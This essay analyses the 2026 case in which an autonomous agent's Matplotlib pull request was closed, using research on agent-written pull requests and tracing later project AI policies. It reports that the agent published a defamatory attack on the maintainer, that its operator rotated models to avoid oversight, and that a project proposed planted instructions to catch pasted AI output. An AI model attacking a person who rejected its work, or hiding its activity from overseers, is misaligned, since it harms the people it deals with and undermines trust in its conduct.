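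A person could have done any of this, but the combination would have suggested an agent to someone who knew OpenClaw, as Shambaugh did. He wrote on The Shamblog that he had been trying Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his own computer and following OpenClaw agents as they spread onto the open internet. He had already identified the account as an agent when the attack appeared.

Shambaugh was right that Rathbun was an AI agent. Rathbun complained the same night that Shambaugh had closed the pull request "because I'm an AI agent", and the operator later confirmed that it was one. If Rathbun had been a human newcomer, the mistake would have been easy to fix, because closing a pull request on GitHub doesn't normally stop its author from replying, and a maintainer can reopen it.

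### What the closing comment relied on

Shambaugh wrote that he was closing the pull request because the contributor was an AI agent and the issue was for humans. He didn't mention the failed build, the false rule about two-dimensional arrays or anything else in the code. Rathbun complained that there had been "No technical review", and Shambaugh's comment doesn't contain one. Shambaugh may have read the code and seen no need to discuss it, or he may not have read it.

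Matplotlib had two restrictions that could have justified the closing. The contributing guide required that any new code in the project have a human who understood it and could explain it. A separate restriction, in the discussion under #31130, reserved one task for human contributors. Shambaugh cited only the restriction on that task.

| | Human who understands the code | Task kept for humans |
|---|---|---|
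| Where the maintainers published it | Contributing guide, with a pointer on the pull request form | Discussion under #31130 |
| What it covered | All new code | This issue |
| Could the operator have satisfied it by reviewing and explaining the agent's code? | Arguably yes | Probably not |
| Did Shambaugh cite it when closing? | No | Yes |

Both rules applied to this pull request, but the general requirement would have been harder to use in a two-sentence comment. It depends on whether a person had read the code and could answer for it, which nobody can tell from an account's profile. Some people who run agents do check each change before submitting it, so Shambaugh would have had to ask, or assume that nobody had checked this one. To apply the restriction on the task, he only needed to know that the contributor was an agent, and he already knew that.

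However, the maintainers had published this restriction much less prominently, in the comments under a single issue, and may not have done so before the agent submitted its code. Still, anyone working on that issue had good reason to read the comments, and an agent can read them in seconds.

If the agent had chosen an ordinary bug, the restriction on the task would not have applied. Shambaugh would have had to rely on the general requirement, and the natural comment would have been to ask who was responsible for the code.

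Two days later, on The Shamblog, he did rely on it, and he called the closing "routine". This doesn't contradict his comment, since a pull request can fail two requirements at once, but readers who knew only the blog post would have misunderstood what he told the agent. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* gives the reason he stated in his comment, that the issue was open only to humans.

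The agent made the decision sound broader than it was. In the attack, which Shambaugh excerpted on The Shamblog, it claimed he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". He had written about only one issue, though in practice the November rules left an unattended agent few ways to contribute elsewhere in Matplotlib.

### The 59-hour record

Whether this pull request met the general requirement depends on what the operator was doing on the evening of 10 February. The two main pieces of evidence are the account's GitHub activity and the operator's own story.

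Shambaugh had asked publicly for help analysing the account's behaviour, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to do it. Shambaugh then collected fuller data and reported on The Shamblog that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published its attack eight hours into that period.

Combining this with the intervals above gives a rough timetable:

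| Event | Hours since the stretch began |
|---|---|
| Activity begins on Tuesday evening | 0 |
| Agent opens the pull request | 6 or later |
| Shambaugh closes it | About 7½ |
| Agent publishes the attack | 8 |
| Activity ends on Friday morning | 59 |

Shambaugh took the record as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. That seems right for the stretch as a whole. A person working alone can't post at regular intervals for two and a half days, and it would be odd for several people to take turns running a hobby account.

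The evidence that a program was running the account is weaker for the pull request itself, which came six to eight hours into the stretch of activity. Many people spend that long at a computer. If the account had gone quiet after the attack, the record would have fitted a person using a chatbot just as well. The activity over the following 51 hours points to a program, but it is evidence about the earlier hours only if we assume the account was run the same way throughout.

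The record also can't rule out that a person checked on the agent occasionally. It consists of activity on GitHub, so it wouldn't include a private message from the operator telling the agent to submit the change or approving it. Shambaugh wrote that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack. He had also sorted the activity by time of day, which can sometimes reveal when a person sleeps. He thought the result mostly showed when users in the United States were awake, because many of the agent's posts were responses to other people.

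### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator wanted to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software, and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to set up cron jobs (tasks that a computer runs on a schedule) to check for mentions of itself on GitHub, find projects, write code and open pull requests. The schedule would explain the regular intervals in the activity record.

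The operator also switched the agent between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. It is therefore unclear which model wrote the Matplotlib change.

The operator supervised the agent lightly, writing, "On a day-to-day basis, I do very little guidance." Typical messages to the agent were "What code did you fix?" and "Respond how you want." Someone who had reviewed a change before the agent submitted it wouldn't need to ask the first question. These habits make it likely that nobody checked #31132 before the agent submitted it, but the operator was not describing that pull request specifically.

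The operator's account calls for caution because the claim of minimal supervision supports the operator's denial of having started the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh nevertheless believed that the attack was unplanned and that the agent had probably written it alone. For the pull request, the same claim counts against the operator. Matplotlib wanted a person who understood the code, so an operator trying to defend the submission would have done better to claim to have read it.

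The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file describing its personality. Much of it concerns attitude. It told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and that it shouldn't stand down when it was right. A few lines bear on the pull request:

- The agent should "always figure it out first", read the documentation and check the context, and ask only if it was stuck.
- It should be "not a slop programmer".
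- It could revise the file itself, provided that it told the user.

Nothing in the file required a person's approval before the agent submitted code. The instruction to check the context should have led the agent to the discussion under the issue and to the contributing guide. It either didn't read them or read them and submitted the code anyway. The file permitted revision, so the published version may not be the one the agent was using on 10 February. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history.

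The agent's own account of its supervision is hard to rely on. In a comment that Shambaugh quoted on The Shamblog, it said it had received guidance to settle issues with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing", but only after the Matplotlib incident. (Tokens are the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model.) This roughly matches the account of the operator, who recalled telling the agent to "act more professional" after it reported negative feedback. But in the same comment, the agent gave its own account name as the person who had deployed it. Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight.

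The evidence makes it unlikely that a person read the code before the agent submitted it. Even if the operator had read all of it, that would have been little use to Matplotlib, because the maintainers needed someone who could answer questions about the change. They didn't know who the operator was when Shambaugh closed the pull request. Shambaugh hadn't asked for such a person, so the operator never had to refuse, but the operator didn't appear until mid-February, and then anonymously.

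### The attack and the apology

After publishing the post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, the agent linked to it in the pull request's thread, where Longterm Wiki counted 245 thumbs down and seven thumbs up. The agent listed appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers only as something to consider later. In another post also dated 11 February, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, it wrote "I crossed a line" and said it was apologising on the pull request. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post attacking Shambaugh, and it kept submitting code to other projects.

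## Why Matplotlib wanted a human contributor, and the objections

When Shambaugh closed the pull request, he told the agent only that the issue was for humans. Tim Hoffmann later gave a longer explanation in the same thread, and Shambaugh, writing after the attack, endorsed it and added his own. They wanted a human contributor because reviewing code takes a lot of work, they had set the task so that somebody could learn from it, a person has to answer for new code, and people are the ones who look at charts.

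Shambaugh also answered the complaint that he had rejected faster code. He wrote that speed was "just one goal among many" and named review burden, trust, communication and the health of the community as others.

### Cheap code and slow review

Hoffmann argued that agents make code easy to produce, so projects receive more of it, but it is still reviewed by hand and the work falls on a few people. GitHub, which sells a coding agent, argues likewise in *The cost of saying yes has changed* that code now takes less effort to produce, but no less to understand, review and own.

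The argument is weak when applied to #31132 alone, because a maintainer could probably have checked the three listed replacements in 15 minutes. Hoffmann and Shambaugh may well have spent longer than that explaining why no maintainer would check them.

But Hoffmann was writing about agents' pull requests in general. If the maintainers review one unattended agent's pull request because it is short, they have no obvious reason to refuse the next fifty. His argument therefore depends on how many such pull requests arrive and how many are good.

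The evidence that more pull requests are arriving is fairly consistent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 programmers with experience of code review, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Among the respondents, 77.8% said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the rise moderate or significant. These figures are impressions rather than counts, and the researchers recruited some respondents from projects where agents were already active.

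*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop, meaning low-value machine output, in the title or a label. It found 1,786 by the end of July 2026, with the monthly figure rising from 62 in January to 342 in May. Only 76 repositories had any, though, and two of those accounted for about 42% of the total. The true number is certainly higher, because many maintainers close such pull requests without using the word "slop". Some of the rise may come from wider use of the word.

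In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (9 March 2026), Shambaugh told Weiss that he estimated from his own experience that slop had grown to at least several times its old level. Most of it still came from people driving chatbots or agents, he said, and agents contributing by themselves were the new part. This weakens the case for turning unattended agents away because of the burden on maintainers, since doing so would have removed only a small part of that burden at the time.

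### How often maintainers merge agents' code

Agents' code is often good enough to merge. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,799 closed pull requests that five coding agents had written in repositories with at least 500 stars, all with at least one human comment. Maintainers had merged 6,179 of them (63%), with rates from 54% for Devin to 71% for Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) used a different selection of pull requests and reports a wider range, from 45% for Copilot to 83% for Codex.

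Peralta and colleagues also read a sample by hand. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested or made changes, and 15% had needed such changes. Of 353 rejected ones, only 36% were clear failures by the agent. Another 31% were rejected for process reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the researchers found no visible reason for the remaining third. Shambaugh's closing would presumably count as a process rejection, since the reason he gave had nothing to do with the code.

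Maintainers still seem to merge people's pull requests more often than agents'. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports of this difference. The most useful comparison, by Watanabe and colleagues and reported in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), covers developers who submitted both kinds of pull request to the same projects. Maintainers merged the ones made with Claude Code less often than the ones the developers wrote themselves.

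The figures on review effort conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less, even allowing for their length. But according to Rahman and colleagues, an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code.

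A pull request can also be merged quickly because nobody reviewed it. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests studied by Agarwal and colleagues had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the human rate of about 14%. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. In 21.5% of human ones, it was the developer who had written the change. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if the agent's user counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

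A larger problem is that several of the studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that AIDev does not separate agents acting alone from agents that a person has set to work on a task. The subset used in that paper contains 33,596 pull requests from 1,797 developers, or about 19 each. That average suggests programmers using a tool on projects they know rather than strangers' bots searching for projects to contribute to, although the data could include both. MJ Rathbun was a stranger's bot, so the favourable merge rates probably overstate its chances of having a pull request merged.

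The review time per merged change is the time spent on each pull request divided by the fraction merged. If a maintainer spends 20 minutes on each pull request, a merged change takes about 32 minutes of review at the 63% merge rate found by Peralta and colleagues. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers had merged 11 of their 1,786 pull requests, and at that rate a merged change would take 54 hours.

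The second figure was almost bound to be extreme, because it covers pull requests that maintainers had already condemned, and no one spends 20 minutes on each of those. The typical unmerged one was closed in about six hours, and the typical pull request in the set received one comment. But a maintainer has to know which kind a pull request is before deciding how long to spend on it, and checking who sent it takes much less time than reading the code. The maintainers studied by Raskin and colleagues cited the author's profile in 82 cases and a breach of the project's AI policy in 141. They gave no reason in 439, so Shambaugh's two sentences were more than many contributors get.

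Maintainers could try to avoid this problem by having AI do the reviewing too. Hoffmann was describing review as it stood in February 2026, and Shambaugh wrote in the thread that the tradeoffs would change as AI became more capable and reliable. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) concedes that reviewing agents may reduce the technical work but leaves open whether they would preserve what contribution and review do for a community of people, which was the maintainers' other concern.

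### Whether good first issues keep anyone

Shambaugh had written #31130 to teach a beginner how to work with Matplotlib. On The Shamblog, he called the teaching and community-building "wasted on ephemeral AI agents".

A commenter there, posting as Anon, objected that it made no sense to leave a performance gain "on the table forever" in case a beginner turned up one day. Anon asked whether Shambaugh would also have turned away a senior developer, and suggested that the agent was itself a beginner that had picked an easy issue because it had to start somewhere.

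"Forever" is unfair, since the issue was probably less than a day old. The question about senior developers is a better objection. Shambaugh had told the agent that the issue was for human contributors, which includes human experts, even though they would learn nothing from swapping one NumPy function for another. If the purpose is teaching, the maintainers should discourage experts too. The Python developer who asked colleagues in 2017 to stop fixing easy issues was asking this of experts, so the principle is older than the dispute over AI. Still, the wording under #31130 excluded agents more clearly than it excluded experts.

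The comparison of the agent with a beginner fails because teaching the agent would have had little lasting benefit. A review comment doesn't change the language model underneath an agent. OpenClaw can save notes for the agent to read later, so a reviewer's correction of its mistaken rule about two-dimensional arrays could in principle have lasted. But the operator left the agent running for only six days after the attack, so anything a maintainer had taught it would have been of no use by the end of the month.

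It is less clear that the maintainers' effort is worthwhile when the contributors are people. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka et al., 2026) examined 3,300 good first issues from 30 popular projects between July 2021 and June 2025. Newcomers submitted pull requests for 27% of them. The other 73% went to someone else or to nobody, which gives Anon's complaint some support.

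Maintainers have also been merging fewer of the newcomers' attempts. The rate fell from 61.9% in the year to June 2023 to 42.2% in the year to June 2025. A comparison with the agents is uncomfortable:

| Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Agents' work with human comments (Peralta and colleagues) | 63% |
| Newcomers' work on good first issues, four years (Hoshikawa and colleagues) | 53% |
| The same, final year only | 42% |
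| Pull requests marked as AI slop (Raskin and colleagues) | 0.6% |

The rows come from different projects, and Hoshikawa and colleagues counted pull requests still open as unmerged, while Peralta and colleagues left them out. Their "newcomers" were new to a particular project, but not necessarily to programming. Still, it would be hard to argue from these figures that a maintainer who only wants working code should prefer beginners, so the case for beginners has to be that some of them keep contributing.

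Most don't. *Same Project, Different Start* (2026) begins from the observation that most newcomers leave after a single contribution. An older study by Jensen and colleagues followed newcomers on the mailing lists of four large projects and found that about one in 17 stayed, as *A Simple NLP-based Approach to Support Onboarding and Retention* (2018) recounts. Putting that together with the 27% gives a crude estimate. A hundred good first issues would attract newcomers to 27, and one or two of those newcomers would stay. (The two figures come from different projects and different decades, so this is good for an order of magnitude at most.)

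One or two people per hundred issues might not be a poor return for a project of Matplotlib's size. Only 29 people appear in its list of authors for most of 2025, and one more who stayed long enough to review other people's work would ease the shortage Hoffmann described. Leaving a good first issue open also does little harm when the improvement is too small for users to notice.

Some evidence suggests that the help newcomers get matters more than the task. *Same Project, Different Start* matched 2,001 people who joined through organised events, such as Google Summer of Code, with 2,001 who arrived by themselves, across 330 projects. In the event group, 12.1% became core contributors, a higher share than among those who arrived alone. Of those who came through mentoring programmes, 68.9% worked steadily every week for their first 12 weeks, while 57.0% of those who arrived alone contributed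 on and off. Steady workers stayed for a median of 13 months, compared with 8 months for people who did most of their work at the start.

However, mentoring programmes choose their participants, so they may pick people who would have stayed anyway. Participants who lost their programme's support also left sooner than people from unmentored events who kept going by themselves. And Matplotlib was offering a short task, a chat room and a patient reviewer, which is much less than a mentoring programme provides.

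An easy first task also doesn't turn a newcomer into a maintainer. *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor* (2024) tested common advice to newcomers on more than a thousand projects. Following four of the recommendations was associated with acceptance of a first patch in most settings. But three suited only newcomers, and people who wanted to become long-term contributors did better to drop them after the first patch. On that evidence, #31130 could have given someone a first contribution, but whether they kept contributing would have depended on what came next.

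Agents may be making maintainers less willing to label tasks for newcomers. Hoshikawa and colleagues found that the share of issues labelled this way fell by 31% after January 2024. The video downloader yt-dlp introduced protections against spam in August 2024, and its labelling dropped sharply. Godot, a game engine, labelled none for 17 months, during which it changed its guidelines to deal with spam. The researchers call the link to AI anecdotal, and other projects cut back without visibly changing their rules. But if agents take the easy tasks as soon as they appear, maintainers have little reason to spend an evening writing one, and beginners lose the chance to learn from it.

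### Someone to answer for the code

Shambaugh wrote in the thread that he couldn't tell how much human oversight the agent had, but that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. The contributing guide already required contributors to understand their changes and be able to explain them.

This demand is common among reviewers, and it is narrower than a ban on AI. The reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not consider AI authorship in itself a reason to reject a pull request. They were willing to review one if it had a limited scope, a rationale based on the project, testing beyond CI, a responsive contributor, and an identifiable person who would maintain the code after it was merged. Rahman and colleagues call the work reviewers have to take on when these are missing "reviewability debt".

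MJ Rathbun's pull request would have done reasonably well on that list. Its final version was small, Shambaugh's issue explained the rationale, and the agent responded to comments faster than any volunteer could. But the pull request had little testing beyond CI, and no identifiable person was responsible for it.

The obvious objection is that human newcomers don't look after their code either. If most of them leave after one contribution, the maintainers will have to repair their code two years later, just as they would have had to repair the agent's. Many contributors also use pseudonyms, and no one checks their identity. On this view, the maintainers were demanding a commitment from an agent's operator that they rarely get from a beginner.

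That is a fair point about the years after the merge, but much of the benefit comes earlier, during review. When a reviewer asks why a change is safe, a good answer is evidence that the contributor understands the code, because it is hard to explain something well without understanding it. Rahman and colleagues describe this using signaling theory, the study of how visible signs stand in for qualities that nobody can observe directly. A sign is only useful if it is hard to fake. Language models can produce confident explanations almost effortlessly, so an explanation alone is now much weaker evidence of understanding. The description of #31132, for example, was clear and well organised but wrong about two-dimensional arrays.

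A person who runs an agent can supply what is missing by reading the code and joining the conversation. Programmers on the Scientific Python forum, which is shared by related projects, were arguing for something similar. In *Community Considerations Around AI Contributions*, stefanv had proposed guidelines that recommended contributors fully understand their changes, and a developer of the image viewer napari replied that "recommend" should be "request" or even "require". Another participant thought the flood of AI contributions might lead more people to learn to review code and then do it for the projects, since everyone who uses an AI tool now has to review its output (or admit that they didn't).

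Copyright came up in the same thread, since a model may reproduce somebody's code without its licence and only a person can be held responsible for that. This is a serious concern for a long scientific routine, but it hardly applies to replacing one standard function with another.

A requirement for human responsibility is also easy to evade. Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky because this agent identified itself on its website and didn't write like a human. He expected the difference in writing to fade. Raskin and colleagues found that only 13.9% of the contributors behind the pull requests they studied had disclosed AI use from the start. Closing pull requests from self-declared agents gives other operators a reason not to disclose that they are using one. The maintainers could still insist on a person who would stay in the conversation.

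### A library for human eyes

Shambaugh's remaining reason was specific to Matplotlib. He wrote that the library exists to communicate data visually and that its design has to suit the human visual system, which works very differently from how AI models process images. He thought the project would need human input for a long time.

For some changes this is a strong argument. Suppose a contributor proposes a new default set of colours for maps. Automated tests can confirm that the colours appear where they should, and a program can calculate the contrast between them. But the natural way to find out whether readers see a false ridge in the data where two colours meet is to show people the map. The same goes for the spacing of labels or the thickness of a default line.

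Looking at charts is a poor way to judge the switch to np.vstack().T, because the change was meant to leave every chart as it was. If a replacement had scrambled some positions, a person would have noticed on screen, but Matplotlib's image tests can detect differences too small for a person to see. Shambaugh conceded in the same comment that many maintenance tasks don't affect what the library draws, and #31130 was one of them.

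The claim that Matplotlib will always need people who can judge a chart might support the closing indirectly. If the claim is true, the project needs beginners who will learn to do this, and it should keep some beginners' tasks for them. This repeats the argument about newcomers and adds a reason they should be human.

### Judging the code alone

The agent argued that maintainers should judge code by its quality and ignore who or what wrote it. Shambaugh estimated on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. Anon argued more calmly than the agent that if the code was correct, followed the rules and would benefit the project, refusing it was irrational and amounted to discrimination.

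Open-source programmers have good reason to take seriously the principle of judging only the code. Under it, a maintainer has to accept a correct patch even from a newcomer without a degree, a famous employer or good English. The principle also protects contributors from prejudice, which does affect these decisions. Terrell and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that patterns of acceptance differed depending on a contributor's status and on whether other people could identify the contributor's gender.

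Shambaugh told Weiss in the interview that the agent had borrowed a complaint that would have been just if a person had made it. He said it would be bad to reject someone for belonging to a class of person, and that it is good when people stand up against this, but "we can't apply the same standards to a machine playing a role." Someone who believes that AI systems have interests of their own will not accept this answer. Anon evidently believed they do, since the same comment also asked people to stop torturing the bots. But judging the closing doesn't require settling that question. Even if the agent had interests, it lost very little, because it could have worked on an ordinary bug in one of the thousands of other projects on GitHub.

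Another reply, which doesn't depend on what the agent is, is that maintainers have never judged code alone. Yoshioka and colleagues analysed 40,214 pull requests from people and agents, using 64 measurements of each, and found that attributes of the submitter dominated the outcome for both groups. Some of that may be prejudice, but much of it is probably sensible, since a contributor's record is evidence of whether the code will turn out to be sound and whether somebody will fix it if it isn't. Merging a change means taking it on for years, so a maintainer needs to know about more than the code.

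Matplotlib also did not need the agent to get the code. Shambaugh told Weiss that he found AI "pretty good for boilerplate stuff" in his own work, so he could have given the issue to an agent under his own supervision and had a patch the same evening. GitHub recommends handing small, bounded tasks to an agent and reviewing the result before deciding what to do with it. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* describes projects whose maintainers use AI heavily and refuse all outside code, whether written by people or by AI. When maintainers have the same tools as strangers, an unrequested patch from a stranger's agent saves them very little work, because they would have to check the code either way and would know less about how the stranger's patch was made.

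The agent complained that Matplotlib had merged a change by Shambaugh that improved performance by 25% but refused the agent's change, which improved it by 36%. Both gains were in a sense Shambaugh's, because he had found and timed the improvement that the agent submitted.

The percentages don't show which change was more useful, either. The agent's 36% was a saving of about 7 microseconds out of 21 for a single call without broadcasting. How Shambaugh's 25% compares depends on what he had timed. A 25% cut would save 2,500 microseconds on a drawing step that takes 10 milliseconds, more than 300 times the agent's saving, but only 5 microseconds on another 20-microsecond call. The bigger percentage indicates the better optimisation only if the two tasks take similar time and Matplotlib performs them about equally often.

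The charge of hypocrisy also requires the two changes to be alike in everything except their author. Shambaugh was a maintainer who could explain his change to a reviewer and repair it later. That was the difference that mattered under the contributing guide, and a larger percentage speedup would not have removed it.

### The speed-up that nobody wanted

After the maintainers dropped the speed-up as too fragile and machine-specific, Shambaugh called the argument over this pull request moot. He wrote on The Shamblog, "The code wouldn't have been merged anyway."

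If the maintainers had carefully judged #31132 purely as code, they would still have rejected it, which damages the agent's case by its own standard. Anon's "36% performance improvement" measured only one operation, and other users might not have been able to reproduce it on their own computers.

The decision doesn't help justify Shambaugh's closing of the pull request on 10 February, because the doubts about the speed-up arose in later discussion. At the time, as far as anyone had said, Matplotlib wanted the change and was waiting for the right person to make it.

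John, a commenter on The Shamblog, saw a contradiction in Shambaugh's statements that the maintainers had created the issue to give beginners an easy start and that they wouldn't have merged the code. John argued that a human who had written the same patch would also have been angry about the wasted time when it was rejected, and that the maintainers could have avoided the drama by rejecting the pull request over its performance instead of its author.

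Another commenter, Iori, replied that a pull request can fail for two reasons at once. A human contributor would have received feedback and become a better programmer, a benefit that is lost with an AI.

Iori is right that there is no contradiction in offering a task and later finding that it isn't worth doing, and the maintainers could not have cited on 10 February a conclusion they hadn't reached. Iori also has a point that a beginner would still have gained practice. The rejection might even have been the most instructive part, because many experienced programmers never learn that a speed-up measured on one laptop can disappear on another.

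But the reply makes rejection sound more pleasant than it is. In a study by Steinmacher and colleagues of people whose pull requests were not accepted, about 30% of those surveyed said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again, according to Rahman and colleagues. One common reason for rejection was a mismatch with the project's direction, which is roughly what a beginner would have run into here. Shambaugh had also promised newcomers a real improvement, and it is hard to be proud of a patch that the maintainers decided the project didn't need.

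The maintainers might have merged the same patch from a beginner. The change was harmless where the arrays were one-dimensional, and a reviewer might have accepted a correct patch for a keen newcomer's sake, even though the speed-up was fragile. Shambaugh's remark that the code wouldn't have gone in anyway is believable for the agent's version but less certain for a student's. Giving two contributors different answers to the same few lines would have been consistent with the maintainers' reason for opening the issue.

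John's complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of how the maintainers prepared the task. Shambaugh labelled #31130 for beginners before the maintainers had agreed that they wanted the change, and they looked at it closely only because of the argument over an agent. If they had first timed the two expressions on a few different machines and then drawn some complete figures, a human newcomer would have been spared working on a change that might not be wanted.

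## How Matplotlib and other projects changed their rules afterwards

Matplotlib's maintainers rewrote the AI section of their contributing guide for version 3.11.0, released in June 2026. They changed its title from "Restrictions on Generative AI usage" to "Use of Generative AI" and opened it by conceding that AI tools can be helpful. Most of its rules are stricter than those of November 2025.

### Matplotlib's guide in June 2026

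The maintainers now say that contributors may, for example, use AI to understand the existing code, get ideas for a solution, and translate or proofread their own comments if the wording stays close to the original. Allowing translation relaxed the November ban on AI-written comments, which had made no exception for people who struggle with English.

Matplotlib's maintainers also bar "external AI tooling", such as bots and agents, from opening issues or pull requests and from commenting on GitHub or the project's forum. Contributors may not use AI to solve problems they couldn't have solved without it, or submit AI output they don't fully understand or haven't checked.

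This ban on agents is broader than the version Golin copied on 23 February, which covered AI-generated content posted through automated tools. Under that version, an operator could have argued that an agent was free to post a patch written by a person. The new rule covers posting by an agent, whoever wrote the patch. The word "external" presumably exempts the project's own automation. ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / matplotlib/matplotlib issues and pull requests* lists several routine pull requests from bots, including updates to software that Matplotlib depends on.

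The maintainers didn't say explicitly whether a person may submit code that an AI tool wrote. They probably allow it, because they ask contributors to understand and check AI output, and the pull request form now has an "AI Disclosure" field where contributors say whether and how they used AI. A programmer who could have written a fix by hand can presumably let a tool write it and then check the result.

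Matplotlib's rule is stricter for good first issues, where "pull requests that are AI generated will be closed" regardless of quality. Elsewhere in the project, the maintainers still reject AI-generated work for being of low value, a judgment contributors can dispute. The maintainers say they want newcomers who are genuinely interested in Matplotlib and may stay. They also removed the earlier statement that "any contributions are welcome".

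If this rule had been in the guide in February, Shambaugh could have linked to it, and it wouldn't have mattered when someone wrote the restriction under #31130. The rule wouldn't have helped him recognise the agent, though, because he had put the replacement code in the issue. A student, a student with a chatbot and an unattended agent might all have submitted much the same few lines.

It's also unclear how much AI help makes a pull request "AI generated". The maintainers accept using AI to understand the code, so a beginner can ask a chatbot why the swap fails for two-dimensional arrays. But if the chatbot answers with a corrected line and the beginner copies it, a strict maintainer could close the pull request.

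Under Matplotlib's *Community management guide*, moderators can ban an agent immediately, and on GitHub every maintainer is a moderator. The usual response to disruptive behaviour is a warning, then a temporary ban (a week by default), then a permanent one. Moderators may skip these stages in extenuating circumstances, and one of the guide's two examples is "when the user is an agent or bot". They should explain their reasons publicly where possible, and a banned user can appeal by filing a code of conduct report. The page has no date, so the clause about agents may be older than the MJ Rathbun case.

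A ban on 10 February would have kept the account out of the pull request's thread. But the agent published its attack on its own website, where Matplotlib's moderators have no power, and an operator can open another GitHub account in a few minutes.

### What prompted the changes

The maintainers don't mention MJ Rathbun in the June rules or explain why they made the edits, so any connection with the case is an inference. The inference is stronger for some edits than for others.

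Before the case, a contributor called story645 had opened pull request #31043, "new contributor bot ask for AI usage", to add a question about AI use to the automatic greeting that newcomers receive. Its number is 89 lower than that of the agent's pull request, #31132, which at Matplotlib's usual rate puts it a little over two weeks earlier. WordPress was also changing its pull request form. *Changeset 61593* (westonruter, 2026) added a pointer to the project's AI guidelines on 7 February, three days before Shambaugh closed #31132. By 19 March the form required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and *Changeset 62049* (desrosj, 2026) added an example of how to do it.

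The rule about good first issues looks more like a response to the case, since in February Shambaugh had cited only the comments under a single issue. But LLVM had adopted a similar rule in January, before the case, and the maintainers might have followed its example anyway.

Some of the new wording came from elsewhere or shares a source with other projects. The first two sentences are almost the same as the ones in Cookiecutter Django's *Generative AI*, a page for contributors to a template for building websites. The most likely common source is Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, or an earlier version of it. The Python page's passage on good judgment and critical thinking is nearly identical to one in Cookiecutter Django's page. Its list of acceptable uses also includes an item about understanding existing code, which Matplotlib's list repeats.

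Tim Hoffmann told Golin in early March that he expected Matplotlib's policy to keep changing as the technology and people's use of it developed. The maintainers may have revised it again since June.

### NuttX votes on Matplotlib's text

The debate at NuttX has a documented link to the case, although its developers were already dealing with AI-generated pull requests. On 3 February, a week before the closing, Golin reported that a large number had arrived that week, and Cedro (2026) replied that this had become common in all sorts of projects. Golin doubted that NuttX could stop contributors from using AI. He preferred to warn those who didn't check the output, and to start closing their pull requests if they still didn't check it.

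After the MJ Rathbun pull request, Matteo Golin proposed a trap, and listed #31132 and Matplotlib's AI policy among his references. The maintainers would put instructions in the contributing guide and the pull request form telling AI models to include an unusual word in their answers. They could then identify anyone who pasted an answer without reading it. Shambaugh would have learned nothing new about MJ Rathbun this way, because it had barely hidden what it was. The trap might catch a concealed agent, unless the model recognised the instruction as a trap and ignored it. The NuttX developers were also discussing the trap on a public mailing list.

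When Golin put Matplotlib's text to a vote on 23 February, Jehudi thought its ban on agents was too strict. Jehudi argued that a person might write the code and have AI describe it for the reviewers, perhaps because English is not their first language, and called automatic submission "a natural next step". Jehudi suggested instead a warning that automated tools can lead to low-value pull requests and that users who post them can be banned.

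Golin (2026) accepted AI help with descriptions but refused to allow automatic submission, because it leaves no human in the loop. Jehudi (2026) answered that a person could review an AI-written change and then pass it to a bot that only posts it.

Jehudi is right that the ban excludes some work that a person has checked. But maintainers can't tell from GitHub whether anyone checked it, and asking every time would take up the attention they are trying to save. The careful contributor in Jehudi's example also loses little, since they only have to submit the work themselves. And under Jehudi's wording, MJ Rathbun could have submitted its change and then argued that it was valuable. Another participant backed the strict version for a similar reason, expecting people to treat vague advice as optional.

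By 3 March the vote had turned into a discussion, and Cedro had drafted a harsher rule specific to NuttX. It would have prohibited all AI-generated code and banned offenders on their first contribution. The draft was numbered 1.18, but in July 2026 the NuttX guide for version 13.0.0 still had only the 17 existing rules, none of which mentioned AI. The proposal to adopt Matplotlib's text had evidently stalled.

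An existing NuttX rule might stop an unattended agent anyway. Contributors must supply logs showing that they built and ran their code on at least one real hardware device. MJ Rathbun ran on a virtual machine and had no circuit board to test on, so it could only have met this requirement by inventing the logs. A careless agent might do that, and a reviewer would have trouble spotting a well-made fake.

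### Choices in other projects

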